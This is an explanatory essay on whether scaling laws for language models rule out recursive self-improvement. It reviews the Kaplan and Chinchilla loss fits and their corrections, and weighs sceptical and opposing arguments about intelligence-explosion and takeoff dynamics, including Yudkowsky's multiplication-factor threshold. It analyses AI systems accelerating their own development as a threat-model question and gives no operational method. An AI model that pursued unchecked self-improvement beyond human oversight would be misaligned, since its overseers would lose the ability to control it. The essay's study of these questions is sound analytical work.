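# Do Scaling Laws for Language Models Rule Out Recursive Self-Improvement?

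## What scaling laws measure and what counts as recursive self-improvement

A scaling law for language models is a fitted formula that relates a model's prediction error to its size, the amount of text it was trained on and the computing power used to train it. AI companies fit these formulas to small models and use them to plan large ones. Recursive self-improvement is an older idea, in which AI systems improve AI systems, which then make further improvements, possibly at a growing pace. Scaling laws show steep diminishing returns, and some writers infer from this that language models are below the point at which AI could accelerate its own development. Others reply that the laws are fitted with the things a self-improving system would change held fixed. A third group treats the laws as one term in a feedback loop whose strength can only be determined by measurement.

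### Prediction error

A language model takes in text and gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. In pretraining, the long first phase of training, an algorithm called the optimiser works through billions of tokens of existing text. It compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually came next, then adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers that make up the network) to raise the probability the model gives that token. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct next token.

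Pretraining loss is a language model's average error on text it has not seen. The error for each token is the minus natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token, measured in nats. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 1 would score zero, and one that gave equal probability to every token in a vocabulary of 50,000 would score about 10.8. At a loss of 3 nats, the geometric average of the probabilities given to the correct tokens is about one in twenty; at 2 nats, it is about one in seven. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher, explains in his newsletter Interconnects that the loss in bits (one nat is about 1.44 bits) corresponds to the number of yes-or-no questions needed to reach the answer.

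No model can reach zero loss on real text. Many continuations of "she opened the door and saw" are good English, and even an ideal predictor has to divide its probability among them. The ideal predictor's average loss is the entropy of the text.

### The Kaplan law

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained a large set of Transformers, the network design behind most current language models. The models ran from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion, leaving out the embedding parameters that turn tokens into numbers. The training sets ran from 22 million to 23 billion tokens, drawn from web pages that Reddit users had linked to. Loss fell as a power law in each resource, so long as the other resources were not the bottleneck. With N for parameters, D for training tokens and C for compute, the fits were

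L ∝ N^−0.076, L ∝ D^−0.095, L ∝ C^−0.050

where the last holds for compute that the developer has divided well between a bigger model and more training. Under a power law, multiplying the resource by a given factor always multiplies the loss by the same factor, and the scaling exponent sets how large that effect is. These exponents are very small. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^−0.05, or 0.89, a cut of about 11 per cent. Halving the loss takes 1/0.05 = 20 doublings of compute, and 2^20 is just over a million.

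| Resource | Exponent | Loss cut from doubling it | Loss cut from ten times as much | Increase that halves the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 0.076 | 5% | 16% | about 9,000 times |
| Data | 0.095 | 6% | 20% | about 1,500 times |
| Compute | 0.050 | 3% | 11% | about 1,000,000 times |

Kaplan and colleagues themselves pointed out the diminishing returns, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the law the same way, as a few per cent less loss for each doubling of model size or data.

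A pure power law implies that loss approaches zero as scale increases, but text has nonzero entropy, so the improvement must level off at some point. In 2020, Kaplan and colleagues saw no sign of this across eight orders of magnitude of compute, but they did find that their equations contradict each other at larger scales. Compute-efficient training, as they understood it, adds data slowly, so the compute law eventually predicts a lower loss than the data law allows. The two predictions cross at roughly 10,000 petaflop-days, a trillion parameters, a trillion tokens and a loss of 1.7 nats, with an uncertainty of an order of magnitude either way. Kaplan and colleagues conjectured that this point might mark the entropy of language, where a Transformer has extracted all the predictable information in text. Ten thousand petaflop-days is about 9 × 10^23 operations, and DeepMind's model Gopher used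 5.76 × 10^23 in 2021.

### The Chinchilla law and its correction

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, wrote the floor into the formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the irreducible loss, which would remain with unlimited parameters and data. "Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models" identifies it with the entropy of natural text. A/N^α is the loss added because even a perfectly trained network has only N parameters, and B/D^β is the further loss added by training for finitely many steps on a finite sample. These two terms make up the excess loss, the only part that scale can reduce. Fitting the formula to more than 400 models, with 70 million to 16 billion parameters and 5 to 500 billion training tokens, gave E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

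Getting from this to a law for compute takes one more step. Training costs about 6ND operations, so on a fixed budget more parameters mean fewer tokens. The best split comes where shifting a little compute from one to the other no longer helps, which happens when α·A/N^α equals β·B/D^β. If the developer keeps to that split as the budget grows, both terms shrink in step, and excess loss falls as C^−γ with

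γ = αβ/(α + β)

For exponents of 0.34 and 0.28, that gives 0.095/0.62, or about 0.15. Ten times the compute then cuts the excess loss by 30 per cent.

The constants were faulty. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 data points from a published scatter plot and fitted the formula again. The original fit matched those points badly. It also implied a best ratio of about 70 training tokens per parameter, although DeepMind had trained its own model, Chinchilla, on 20. Its error bars were so narrow that justifying them would have taken some 600,000 training runs. These problems arose because the optimiser that fitted the curve had stopped too early, as one of the original paper's lead authors confirmed, and because the printed values were rounded. Writing 0.28 for 0.2849 changes the data term by about 13 per cent at 100 billion tokens.

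The corrected exponents are 0.348 and 0.366, each with a standard error of 0.02, and the recommended ratio is about 20. For comparison, *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) applies the same formula to runs on C4, a public collection of web text, but sets the two exponents equal.

| Fit | E | A | B | α | β | Excess loss cut from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.34 | 0.28 | 30% |
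| Besiroglu and colleagues, subset of the same runs | 1.82 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.348 | 0.366 | 34% |
| *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, C4 | 1.87 | 521 | 1,488 | 0.353 | 0.353 | 33% |

Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens. For those values, the corrected formula gives about 0.08 nats of excess loss from each of its two terms and a total loss of about 1.97. Ten times the compute would reduce the excess from 0.16 to 0.10 and the total to about 1.92. That is a 34 per cent reduction in excess loss, but less than 3 per cent of the total, which includes the irreducible part. People who quote percentages from scaling laws often don't say which denominator they used.

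There is a fair argument for subtracting the floor, E, from the loss. Kaplan and colleagues imagined appending a random string of tokens to every passage. This would raise the loss by a constant that no model could remove. The distance above that constant would be more meaningful than the total loss, and even a small decrease in it might mark a large gain in quality. But nobody observes E. Researchers estimate it by extrapolating to infinite model size and data, and the correction changed the estimate by 0.12 nats. That is large compared with Chinchilla's entire remaining excess over E, which is about 0.16 nats (0.23 with the original constants). Whether E also limits a model's ability is a separate question.

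Most of the gap between the two laws' exponents, 0.05 and 0.15 or more, comes from differences in parameter counting, model size and curve fitting. In *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, Pearce and Song (2024) started from the Chinchilla formula, counted only non-embedding parameters, used the smaller model sizes of the 2020 experiments and fitted a power law with no floor. This gave exponents of 0.066 and 0.069, near the 0.057 that the 2020 team measured at a fixed batch size (their 0.050 is adjusted for the best batch size). Over the range they examined, a curve that flattens towards a floor looks like a straight, shallow power law.

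The two teams also disagreed on how to use more compute. With ten times the compute, the 2020 law called for a model 5.5 times as large and only 1.8 times the data, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended increasing both by the same factor. In *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024), Porian, Wortsman and colleagues reproduced the older result by training models with the 2020 set-up, including its batch size and learning-rate schedule. Pearce and Song attribute most of this discrepancy, too, to how the 2020 study counted parameters and to its use of small models.

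The later advice has held up well. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found that the parameter counts behind the Chinchilla fit were ambiguous by up to 15.2 per cent, but that choosing among them did not meaningfully change the fitted constants or the ratio of 20. The exponents are less robust. When the team added a constant to every parameter count, the kind of shift that including or excluding embeddings produces, α ranged from 0.20 to 0.48 and E from 1.57 to 1.90.

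Extrapolating from scaling laws is even less reliable. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla formula fits its own data well but that its forecasts for larger runs get worse as the gap in compute widens. No model in the original fit had more than 16 billion parameters, so even the calculation for Chinchilla above is an extrapolation, and any estimate for much larger systems depends even more on the formula.

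### What a fit holds fixed

A scaling law describes one way of training. Researchers choose a family of architectures, a source of text, an optimiser and a training objective, then vary model size, data and compute within those choices. If they change any of those four choices, the constants they fitted earlier may no longer apply.

Some of these choices matter more than others. Kaplan and colleagues varied the ratio of width to depth in Transformers by a factor of 40, and the loss hardly changed. Switching to a different family of models had a larger effect. LSTMs, an older design that reads text one step at a time, matched Transformers on tokens early in a passage but did worse on later ones. The paper's models scored worse on books and Wikipedia than on the web text they were trained on, by a roughly constant amount, while the exponent stayed almost the same. The prefactors are more arbitrary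 than the exponent because they depend on the vocabulary and on how text is split into tokens.

The optimiser and learning-rate schedule also affect the loss. Hoffmann and colleagues got lower losses with AdamW than with its predecessor Adam, whatever the schedule, and clearly worse results when the schedule was more than 25% longer than the training run. *Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models* (2025) changes the training objective, fitting the Chinchilla formula to models that learn to restore corrupted text instead of predicting the next token. The exponents are similar, but the best recipe uses 2.2 to 6.7 times more data than Chinchilla's, with a correspondingly smaller model.

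The fitting procedure is also one of the fixed choices, as the Chinchilla correction showed. *(Mis)Fitting* (2025), a survey of scaling-law research, finds that the equation, the training set-up and the fitting method all vary across the literature, and that changing them can alter the results significantly. It counts 45 papers that quantify a law and only 28 that describe how they fitted the curve.

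The laws are still useful, but an exponent of 0.05 describes a particular training recipe. Hoffmann and colleagues treated their two exponents this way, writing that future models and training approaches should aim to raise them. Both were below the one-half that theory suggests for simpler cases. If both reached one-half, γ would be a quarter, and ten times the compute would remove 44 per cent of the excess loss. Their own result is a small example of a change in recipe. Chinchilla used the same compute as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and more than four times the data, and outperformed it on a wide range of tasks. Kaplan and colleagues listed the lack of a solid theory as their first caveat, because without one it is hard to tell when the laws can be trusted.

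### Three meanings of recursive self-improvement

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) credit Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, with popularising the term "recursive self-improvement" in 2001 and 2008, and find that people have since used it inconsistently.

In the loosest sense, recursive self-improvement means that AI contributes to AI research. A language model that writes part of the code for training its successor meets this definition. Almost any technology in history would meet a similar one, since people have long used tools to make better tools. A scaling law could hardly rule out self-improvement in this sense.

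In 2026, Favaro and Clark defined recursive self-improvement more strictly, requiring that AI has fully automated the research. Cunningham and colleagues distinguish full automation from automatability, where AI could make improvements at least as good as those of human researchers at the same cost. A company might reach automatability and still employ people because of regulation or because new methods spread slowly.

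The most demanding sense of recursive self-improvement is self-sustaining acceleration, in which AI progress keeps speeding up with human labour and physical compute held fixed. Full automation would not necessarily bring this about. Cunningham and colleagues show that good ideas may become harder to find faster than automated researchers become better at finding them, in which case progress would slow even in a laboratory with no humans. Writers often assume otherwise, as the mathematician I. J. Good did in 1965 when he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines and that "there would then unquestionably be an intelligence explosion". Acceleration does not strictly require full automation either, since sufficiently strong partial help from AI could also produce it. An argument from scaling laws may therefore rule out one of these senses without bearing on another.

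### Slowing, exponential and accelerating progress

In this literature, the quantity that speeds up or slows down is usually algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. If a new method reaches last year's loss with half the compute, efficiency has doubled. Effective compute is algorithmic efficiency multiplied by physical compute.

Suppose the number of researchers and the stock of chips stay constant, and AI systems help with the research. In the slowing regime, each doubling of efficiency takes longer than the one before. In the accelerating regime, each doubling takes less time. The exponential regime, where every doubling takes equally long, is the boundary between these two, and progress is unlikely to stay there because it requires an exact balance. Which regime holds depends on how strongly better algorithms, and the more capable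 AI they produce, speed up further improvement.

Efficiency can still rise a lot in the slowing regime. If the first doubling took a year and each later one took 10 per cent longer than the one before, efficiency would rise 64-fold in under eight years. In the accelerating regime, if each doubling instead took three-quarters as long as the last, infinitely many would fit into four years. Cunningham and colleagues reserve the term "intelligence explosion" for growth without limit in finite time. They expect the strength of the feedback to change as bottlenecks appear, so a system could enter the accelerating regime and leave it again.

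Loss can level off in any of these regimes, even while efficiency is accelerating. With the corrected Chinchilla constants, each doubling of effective compute removes about 12 per cent of the excess loss above E, if the new method acts exactly like extra compute. If those doublings come faster and faster, the loss still only approaches E from above.

A fitted loss curve cannot by itself show which regime a system is in or could enter. The curve describes how loss changes when compute grows and the recipe stays the same, while the regime depends on how the pace of improvement changes when the recipe gets better and compute stays the same. L(N, D) has no term for research output. Arguing from the curve to the regime, in either direction, therefore requires further claims about how much research ability a given fall in loss brings and how far that research can move the curve.

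## The case that scaling laws put language models below recursive self-improvement

Arguing that scaling laws rule out self-sustaining acceleration requires a threshold that language models fall short of. Yudkowsky (2013), a defender of the intelligence explosion, introduced the threshold used in this debate in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, using the example of the first nuclear reactor.

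### The multiplication factor k

When a neutron splits a uranium atom, the atom releases more neutrons, some of which split other atoms. The multiplication factor k is the average number of neutrons that one neutron produces this way. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows exponentially if k is above 1. Yudkowsky asked a similar question about intelligence: if an AI system improves by one unit and uses that improvement to work on its own design, how many more units does it gain?

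With a constant k, the first unit leads to k more, those lead to k², and so on. When k is below 1, the total is 1/(1 − k) units, or two units if k is 0.5 and ten if k is 0.9. When k is exactly 1, every round adds as much as the last, and when k is above 1, the rounds keep growing. A k below 1 therefore still allows feedback, possibly a lot. An argument that k is below 1 can count only against self-sustaining acceleration, not against looser senses of recursive self-improvement.

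Yudkowsky set out the sceptic's case himself and called it the "intelligence fizzle". In this argument, most search spaces are exponentially large, so a program has to do exponentially more work for each equal step in performance. An AI that invests work w in improving itself then gets back only log(w), and if it reinvests that, it gets log(w + log(w)). If w is one million, the first return is about 13.8 (using natural logarithms), and reinvesting it raises the return by only about 0.00001, so self-improvement stalls almost immediately.

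Yudkowsky also described two other cases. If k is slightly above 1, AI behaves like the world economy, which has grown roughly exponentially for decades. If k is well above 1, and the system can reinvest quickly without waiting for new chip factories, the result is an explosion. He added in a footnote that he was not arguing by analogy from uranium to minds, and that he thought nobody in 2013 understood AI algorithms well enough to calculate k.

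### Diminishing returns

Scaling laws seemed to provide the missing measurement. *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML*, a LessWrong forum post from around the end of 2022, argues that the power laws for language models imply that Yudkowsky's k is below 1. The argument runs as follows, with its unstated steps filled in.

1. A gain in ability starts a self-sustaining process only if it leads to a further gain at least as large.
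2. Language models gain ability by lowering their loss, and they lower their loss by using more compute and data.
3. Loss falls as a power law with a small exponent, so each equal step costs more than the one before.
4. The ability that comes with one step does not give access to enough extra compute and data to pay for the next.
5. Therefore k is below 1.

Only the third premise is supported by data. Halving the excess loss takes about 49 times as much compute under the corrected Chinchilla constants.

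The fourth premise matters just as much, and the post treats it as the main uncertainty. Nobody knew how quickly a lower loss leads to more compute. In a loop that ran on compute alone, a model with half its predecessor's excess loss would have to bring in about 49 times its predecessor's compute to make the next halving possible. That is a large increase, but in a market where the best product takes most of the customers, a small lead in quality can bring a large lead in revenue, which can buy chips. The strict definition of self-sustaining acceleration holds physical compute fixed, so under that definition the 49-fold gain would have to come from better software, which a scaling law treats as constant.

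A sublinear power law does not by itself imply a low k, so the argument needs its fourth premise, which the post comes close to skipping. Suppose a system of ability x can build a successor of ability 10√x. Doubling x improves the successor by only 41 per cent, so returns are strongly sublinear. Yet a system that starts at 1 builds one at 10, which builds one at 32, then 56, then 75, and the sequence levels off at 100. One extra unit of ability adds five units to the successor at the start and half a unit at the end, so k begins at 5 and falls below 1 only once ability passes 25. A sublinear power law does guarantee that growth of this kind eventually levels off. But whether a given system has already passed the point where k drops below 1 depends on the multiplier, here 10, which the scaling exponent does not determine.

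*Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* reaches a narrower conclusion than its premises might suggest. It says that rapid takeoff looks unlikely "solely by scaling existing models", but allows that scaling could carry a model past a capability threshold that makes a stronger form of self-improvement possible. It also notes that most of the known scaling laws describe language models learning to predict text, and that there were none for some other kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning through self-play. It reports that AI systems have had little success so far at improving algorithms, and that almost nothing is known about the returns.

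Some sceptics think better algorithms couldn't keep the self-improvement loop going. They appeal to complexity theory, which studies how the work a problem requires grows with the problem's size. For example, any method that sorts a list of n items by comparing them in pairs needs, in the worst case, a number of comparisons that grows at least in proportion to n log n. If intelligence is the ability to solve problems, and most interesting problems require work that grows faster than their size, then no redesign will make ability rise in proportion to compute.

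A proven bound is a stronger kind of claim than a fitted curve because it covers every possible algorithm, but nobody has proved one for designing a better language model. Such bounds also leave room for very large gains. Modern solvers for logical satisfiability problems far outperform an unaided person, even though the worst cases probably take exponential time for both.

A more practical worry is the cost of each round of self-improvement. In Yudkowsky's fastest scenario, a program rewrites its own code. But a large language model's parameters don't divide into neat parts that a programmer or another model could inspect and rewrite, so an AI system would generally have to train a better successor. Each training run may cost from tens of millions to billions of dollars.

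By itself, that slows the loop but doesn't necessarily stop it. The reactor's k was 1.0006, and its neutron count doubled only every two minutes because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons came out late. With the same k and no late neutrons, the count would have doubled every tenth of a second. Long training runs could delay the loop in the same way.

Costs push k below 1 only when a round costs more than the improvement earns. In an example from *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, an essay from the time of GPT-4, a company that spends $10 million a year making widgets pays $5 million for a process that is 3 per cent more efficient. The process saves $300,000 a year, so the company needs more than 16 years to recover the money, and the savings can't fund an accelerating series of improvements. The essay expects AI research to meet rising difficulty, a shortage of chips for experiments and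 a lack of training data above human level. It also says that these obstacles might not be strong enough to prevent a runaway loop, and that it was too early to tell whether AI was heading for one.

### Constant exponents near human level

Even if k is below 1 for today's models, it might rise later. The second version of the argument is meant to address this possibility.

1. Scaling exponents stay almost constant over many orders of magnitude.
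2. The same regularity holds for the returns on self-improvement.
3. Those returns are below the threshold for present models.
4. Models will pass human level within the range where the regularity holds.
5. Therefore a sudden change just above human level is unlikely.

*Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* concludes that recursive self-improvement is "unlikely (but not impossible)". It adds that if the regularity extends to more direct kinds of self-improvement, researchers could measure k in small, harmless models and predict it for large ones.

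The post describes k as roughly constant, but the sceptic can make a stronger argument, because k falls as ability rises under any sublinear power law. In the 10√x example, k falls steadily while the exponent stays at one-half. If such a law described how AI systems improve AI systems, and k were already below 1, k would stay below 1 at human level and beyond.

The second premise is the problem. Researchers have found that the exponent relating loss to compute is nearly constant for a given recipe, in experiments that people designed and ran. Even that finding is less firm than it looks, because the fitted exponents depend on how researchers count parameters. The return on self-improvement is a different quantity, and nobody had measured it over even one order of magnitude. The post acknowledges in a footnote that k probably depends on how intelligent the system already is, as well as on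 its environment and goals. For example, more intelligence is worth nothing to a system whose only task is tic-tac-toe. One reply in the comments under *Evidence on recursive self-improvement from current ML* goes further, calling returns "almost definitely not consistent across scales" and adding that what matters is their value around present and near-future models.

A smooth curve also doesn't rule out a threshold. The builders of the Chicago reactor raised k by adding layers of uranium bricks, and Enrico Fermi had calculated that it would pass 1 between layers 56 and 57. His team held the reaction back with neutron-absorbing rods, then drew one out in steps. At each step the neutron count rose and levelled off, but after the last one it kept climbing. This required only a smooth increase in k from just below 1 to just above it. An observer who knew only the earlier neutron counts could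 have missed what was coming. The example isn't evidence that AI has such a threshold, and Yudkowsky didn't offer it as evidence. For AI, k could rise gradually as models take over a growing share of research, without changing the exponent of the loss curve.

### The missing inflection

The third version of the argument is that the historical record shows no acceleration. In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) argues against two publications that forecast catastrophe from superintelligent AI. Some defenders of such forecasts say that takeoff hasn't happened because models are still below a critical level. El Louadi replies that the scaling laws undermine this defence.

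1. If AI systems had begun to drive their own improvement, or were approaching the point of doing so, the curve of progress would bend.
2. Scaling laws show smooth power laws across more than six orders of magnitude.
3. The curve therefore hasn't bent.
4. So nothing in the record supports an appeal to a threshold just ahead.

His main exhibit is a chart for 2012 to 2025. A solid line labelled as the observed loss trajectory runs straight across it, while dashed lines for a fast takeoff fall away sharply. But the solid line contains no measured losses. El Louadi explains that he took the growth of training compute from data by the research group Epoch AI and converted it into loss with the power law of Kaplan and colleagues. If compute grows exponentially, as C = C₀e^(gt), and loss is proportional to C^(−0.05), then

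ln L = constant − 0.05·g·t

This is a straight line on the chart's logarithmic scale, whatever the models of those years were like. It begins eight years before Kaplan and colleagues published the law that generates it. If a laboratory had discovered a method that halved the loss overnight, the line would have stayed the same, because only a change in the growth of compute could bend it. He correctly describes the line's straightness as a "direct mathematical consequence" of the inputs, so it can't count as evidence that no inflection occurred.

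The first premise would still have a problem even if it used real losses instead of calculated ones. If an AI system found a better training recipe, researchers would fit a new curve, lower than the old one and probably just as smooth. Acceleration would show up in how quickly new curves replaced old ones, so the place to look for an inflection is a record of algorithmic progress over time.

Even a smooth record over time would need careful reading, because a trend measured with one kind of researcher gives little guidance about another kind. Yudkowsky made this argument to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had extended Moore's law, the regular doubling of transistor counts, well past the point where his own chart had computers overtaking human brains. Yudkowsky objected that human engineers working at human speed had produced the trend. If the engineers ran on the chips they designed, an equally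 naive extrapolation would have the first doubling take 18 months, the next 9, and the next 4.5, with infinitely many inside 36 months. He didn't believe that number, and used it only to illustrate the Moore's law objection.

El Louadi's second chart compares research spending with annual gains on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Spending rises from $52 billion to a projected $250 billion a year, while the annual gain shrinks from 16.1 points in 2021 to 3.6 in 2025. MMLU scores can't exceed 100 per cent, so gains have to shrink as models approach the top, whatever happens to their ability.

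This chart is less useful than the observation behind it, which is that AI companies have achieved progress by rapidly increasing their inputs. *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen* proposes tracking this pattern. If improvement continues only while spending grows exponentially, the systems aren't yet sustaining it themselves. El Louadi also points out that human teams originated the main architectural advances of 2023 to 2025. Both observations are about whether self-sustaining acceleration had begun by late 2025, and he grants that data up to then don't rule it out later.

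### Research that gets harder

A broader argument for scepticism concerns research in general and uses scaling laws only as support. In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) disputes the claim that self-improving AI will grow in intelligence at an accelerating rate until it exceeds people by orders of magnitude. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish are caught first. Drug companies got more than forty approvals per billion dollars of research in the 1950s and fewer than one in the 2000s, after adjusting for inflation. Between 1971 and 2014, the productivity of semiconductor research fell eighteen-fold, and Moore's law held only because companies put in vastly more labour and capital.

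Thorstad thinks replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't solve this, because easy discoveries are scarce no matter who does the research. He grants that AI systems would cope better than people with a large stock of existing knowledge, and that falling productivity may do little to prevent progress "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond present knowledge. But he argues that a small decline in productivity compounds over many rounds, which makes growth over many orders of magnitude implausible without strong evidence for it.

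But the semiconductor figures also show how much output can grow while research productivity falls. Forty-three years of doubling every two years is about 21 doublings of the transistor count, while eighteen times the research effort is a little over four. Each doubling of effort thus went with about five doublings of output. If chips had been doing the research, and twice the transistors had meant twice the research, the loop would have sped up despite the eighteen-fold decline in productivity. Yudkowsky had noticed the same pattern in Intel's history, where computing power doubled faster than the cost of achieving it.

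Thorstad answers that doubling the transistors does not double the intelligence, and his argument depends more on this point than on the fishing. Between 1972 and 2022, the number of transistors in the best circuits rose from 3,500 to 114 billion, but few people would say that computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He cites a survey of chess, Go, protein folding, weather prediction and oil reservoir modelling, in which exponential growth in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. In a footnote, he adds the scaling laws of language models as another case. He says their power laws fall short of what hyperbolic growth would require and, on the leading fits, do not even give proportional returns.

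Chess shows two weaknesses in this kind of evidence. The first is that the returns depend on what stays fixed. Yudkowsky agrees that exponentially more computing power gives an unchanged chess program only linear gains in Elo, the standard rating of playing strength. But better software added about 500 points with about a fifth of the computing power. He reports that Deep Blue, the machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, was rated about 2,700 at 11.8 billion operations per second, while the later program Deep Rybka 3 reached 3,202 at 2.4 billion.

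The other weakness is the choice of unit. Elo is a logarithmic scale. Every 400 points multiply a player's expected odds of winning by ten, so a linear gain in Elo is an exponential gain in those odds. Pretraining loss is logarithmic too, since it averages the logarithms of probabilities. Calling a return linear or sublinear is informative only once someone has shown that the unit is the right one, and for self-improvement the right unit measures whatever determines the pace of AI research. Thorstad invites his opponents to supply a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially. Sceptics who rely on loss should likewise show that it tracks the relevant ability.

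### Loss as a stand-in for research ability

Thorstad distinguishes intelligence from the ability to design intelligent systems in his reply to the philosopher David Chalmers. Chalmers had proposed that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in this design ability, using the gap between Alan Turing and an average person as his example. Thorstad replies that many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than he was but were still far less capable of designing a computer.

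The argument from scaling laws has to justify the same step, from a model's intelligence to its ability to improve AI, and an earlier one, from the model's loss to its intelligence. If a small fall in loss brought a large gain in research ability, k could still be above 1 despite the steep diminishing returns in the fitted curves. But k could be even lower than the sceptics suppose if research ability rose more slowly than loss fell. Thorstad's argument from declining research productivity doesn't depend on how loss relates to research ability, because it doesn't start from language models. The three arguments that start from language models' scaling laws all assume that the returns to compute, measured in loss, can stand in for the returns to intelligence, measured in improvements to AI.

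## The case that scaling laws do not constrain self-improving systems

Some writers think scaling laws can't rule out self-improving systems, mainly because a fitted scaling exponent doesn't show whether a better training recipe exists. Two research fields could fit the same loss curve to the same models, and so get the same exponent, even if no better recipe existed in one field and a patient search in the other would find a recipe that reaches the same loss with a hundredth of the compute. A self-improving system would spend its effort on this search.

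### One curve per recipe

Let m stand for the training recipe, which researchers hold fixed when they fit a scaling law. The Chinchilla formula then becomes

L(N, D; m) = E(m) + A(m)/N^α(m) + B(m)/D^β(m)

Researchers who vary only model size N and the amount of training data D don't learn how loss responds to a change in the training recipe m, or how much work it takes to find a better recipe. If a self-improving system changed m, every constant in the scaling law could change.

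So the fitted curve alone does not limit what a self-improving system could achieve. In their first argument, the sceptics assume that language models lower their loss by using more compute and data. That is true of the experiments behind the curve, but only because the experimenters held everything else fixed.

It doesn't follow that better recipes are easy to find. The same curve would appear in both of the imagined fields, so it isn't evidence either way. The claim that automated researchers would keep finding better recipes needs evidence about the search itself, such as how much effort past improvements took. Thorstad's argument that research gets harder is about that search, so this objection doesn't affect it.

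A sceptic could also reply that the choice of recipe hardly matters because every sensible architecture ends up on nearly the same curve. In the comments on *Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky*, a post that finds a fairly fast takeoff plausible, one forum user argued that different architectures converge on the same laws in quantitative detail. Another objected that the curves for Transformers, LSTMs and multilayer perceptrons (a simpler kind of network) don't coincide, and that a new architecture might beat Transformers by as much as Transformers beat perceptrons. This commenter thought that some deep bound might limit what anyone can do with a given amount of data and compute, but saw no sign that current architectures are close to it.

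A commenter replying in the same thread cited a chart from the paper that introduced Mamba, a rival to the Transformer. In the chart, the compute needed to reach a given loss varies only about sixfold across five recipes, and the curves rarely cross. With the corrected Chinchilla exponents, switching from the worst recipe to the best would cut the excess loss by only about 27 per cent. But the commenter acknowledged that the narrow range is probably mostly a selection effect. Researchers tend to publish scaling curves for designs that can compete with the Transformer, so these five are a poor sample of what a much larger search might find.

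New recipes could matter a great deal even if they only multiply effective compute by a fixed factor and leave the exponent unchanged. A commenter under *Is "Recursive Self-Improvement" Relevant in the Deep Learning Paradigm?* argued that, over a short sprint, many constant-factor gains can look as good as an improvement in the exponent. Proving that the exponent can't be improved would therefore not give a convincing bound on how far a system could get before its progress stalled. Ten improvements that each made compute go 1.5 times as far would multiply effective compute by about 58 if their effects combined fully, which is more than the 49-fold increase that halves the excess loss. In practice many improvements overlap, and a finite supply of them runs out, so this is a better argument for a burst of progress than for self-sustaining acceleration.

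### Smooth progress up to autonomous research

The commenter who called the laws convergent still thinks a jump is possible. On this view, AI improves gradually until it can do research on its own, after which reaching superintelligence within months becomes technically feasible. The commenter gives unrelated reasons for the two stages. Before autonomous research, progress depends on hardware and investment, which change slowly and, under the scaling laws, produce smooth gains. Once AI systems do the research themselves, it can speed up because they think much faster than people and can use the existing hardware better.

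This argument is consistent with everything the scaling experiments have found, and it resembles Yudkowsky's objection to Kurzweil's extrapolation of Moore's law. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a blogger's summary of a 2021 debate, adds the caveat that if researchers thought a million times faster, inputs other than intelligence would limit the pace of progress. Training runs are one such input in AI research. If researchers spend half their time thinking and half waiting for experiments, infinitely fast thought would only double their pace.

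AI can speed up research before it is fully autonomous, and the argument is weak where it denies this. Programmers were already using Codex, an early code-writing model, when Astral Codex Ten discussed the debate. Suppose AI does a share s of the research in negligible time and people do the rest at their usual speed. Research then runs 1/(1 − s) times as fast, which is twice as fast when s is 50 per cent, ten times at 90 per cent and a hundred times at 99 per cent. Most of the speedup comes near full autonomy, so whether it counts as a jump depends on how quickly AI takes over the last few per cent of the work.

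Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who expects continuous acceleration, argues that AI that is mediocre at self-improvement will come before AI that is great at it. Yudkowsky agrees but says "before" could mean five years or five days. He notes that nuclear chain reactions behave very differently when the neutron multiplication factor, k, is 0.999 than when it is 1.001. Astral Codex Ten questions whether the comparison fits, since nothing in AI research corresponds to neutrons being lost. A system that can keep improving itself at all is already "critical" in some sense, and the important question is whether each new discovery takes more or less time than the last.

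*Critical review of Christiano's disagreements with Yudkowsky* models a late acceleration mathematically by combining two models that Christiano himself had proposed. In the first, ability x grows at a rate proportional to its square, so it follows a hyperbola, rising smoothly toward infinity at a finite date. In the second, a new technology starts out worse than the old one and takes over once it catches up, so the best available technology follows the higher of two smooth curves. As an invented example of the combination, suppose AI that helps researchers in ordinary ways follows x = 20/(20 − t), with t in years, while a design built for self-improvement follows x = 2/(11 − t).

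| Year | Ordinary AI assistance | Design built for self-improvement |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.18 |
| 9 | 1.8 | 1.0 |
| 10 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 10.5 | 2.1 | 4.0 |

Until year 10, anyone who charts only the best system sees a smooth curve heading for infinity in year 20. In year 10 the best system starts improving ten times as fast, and the date moves up to year 11. So a sharp change of pace can follow a smooth record. But an observer could have had warning, because the second design was improving all along and someone could have measured it while it was still inferior. How sharp the change would be in reality depends on a second curve that nobody has fitted. The reviewer cites theoretical models in which self-improvement arrives early relative to other abilities, while Christiano sees nothing special about self-improvement.

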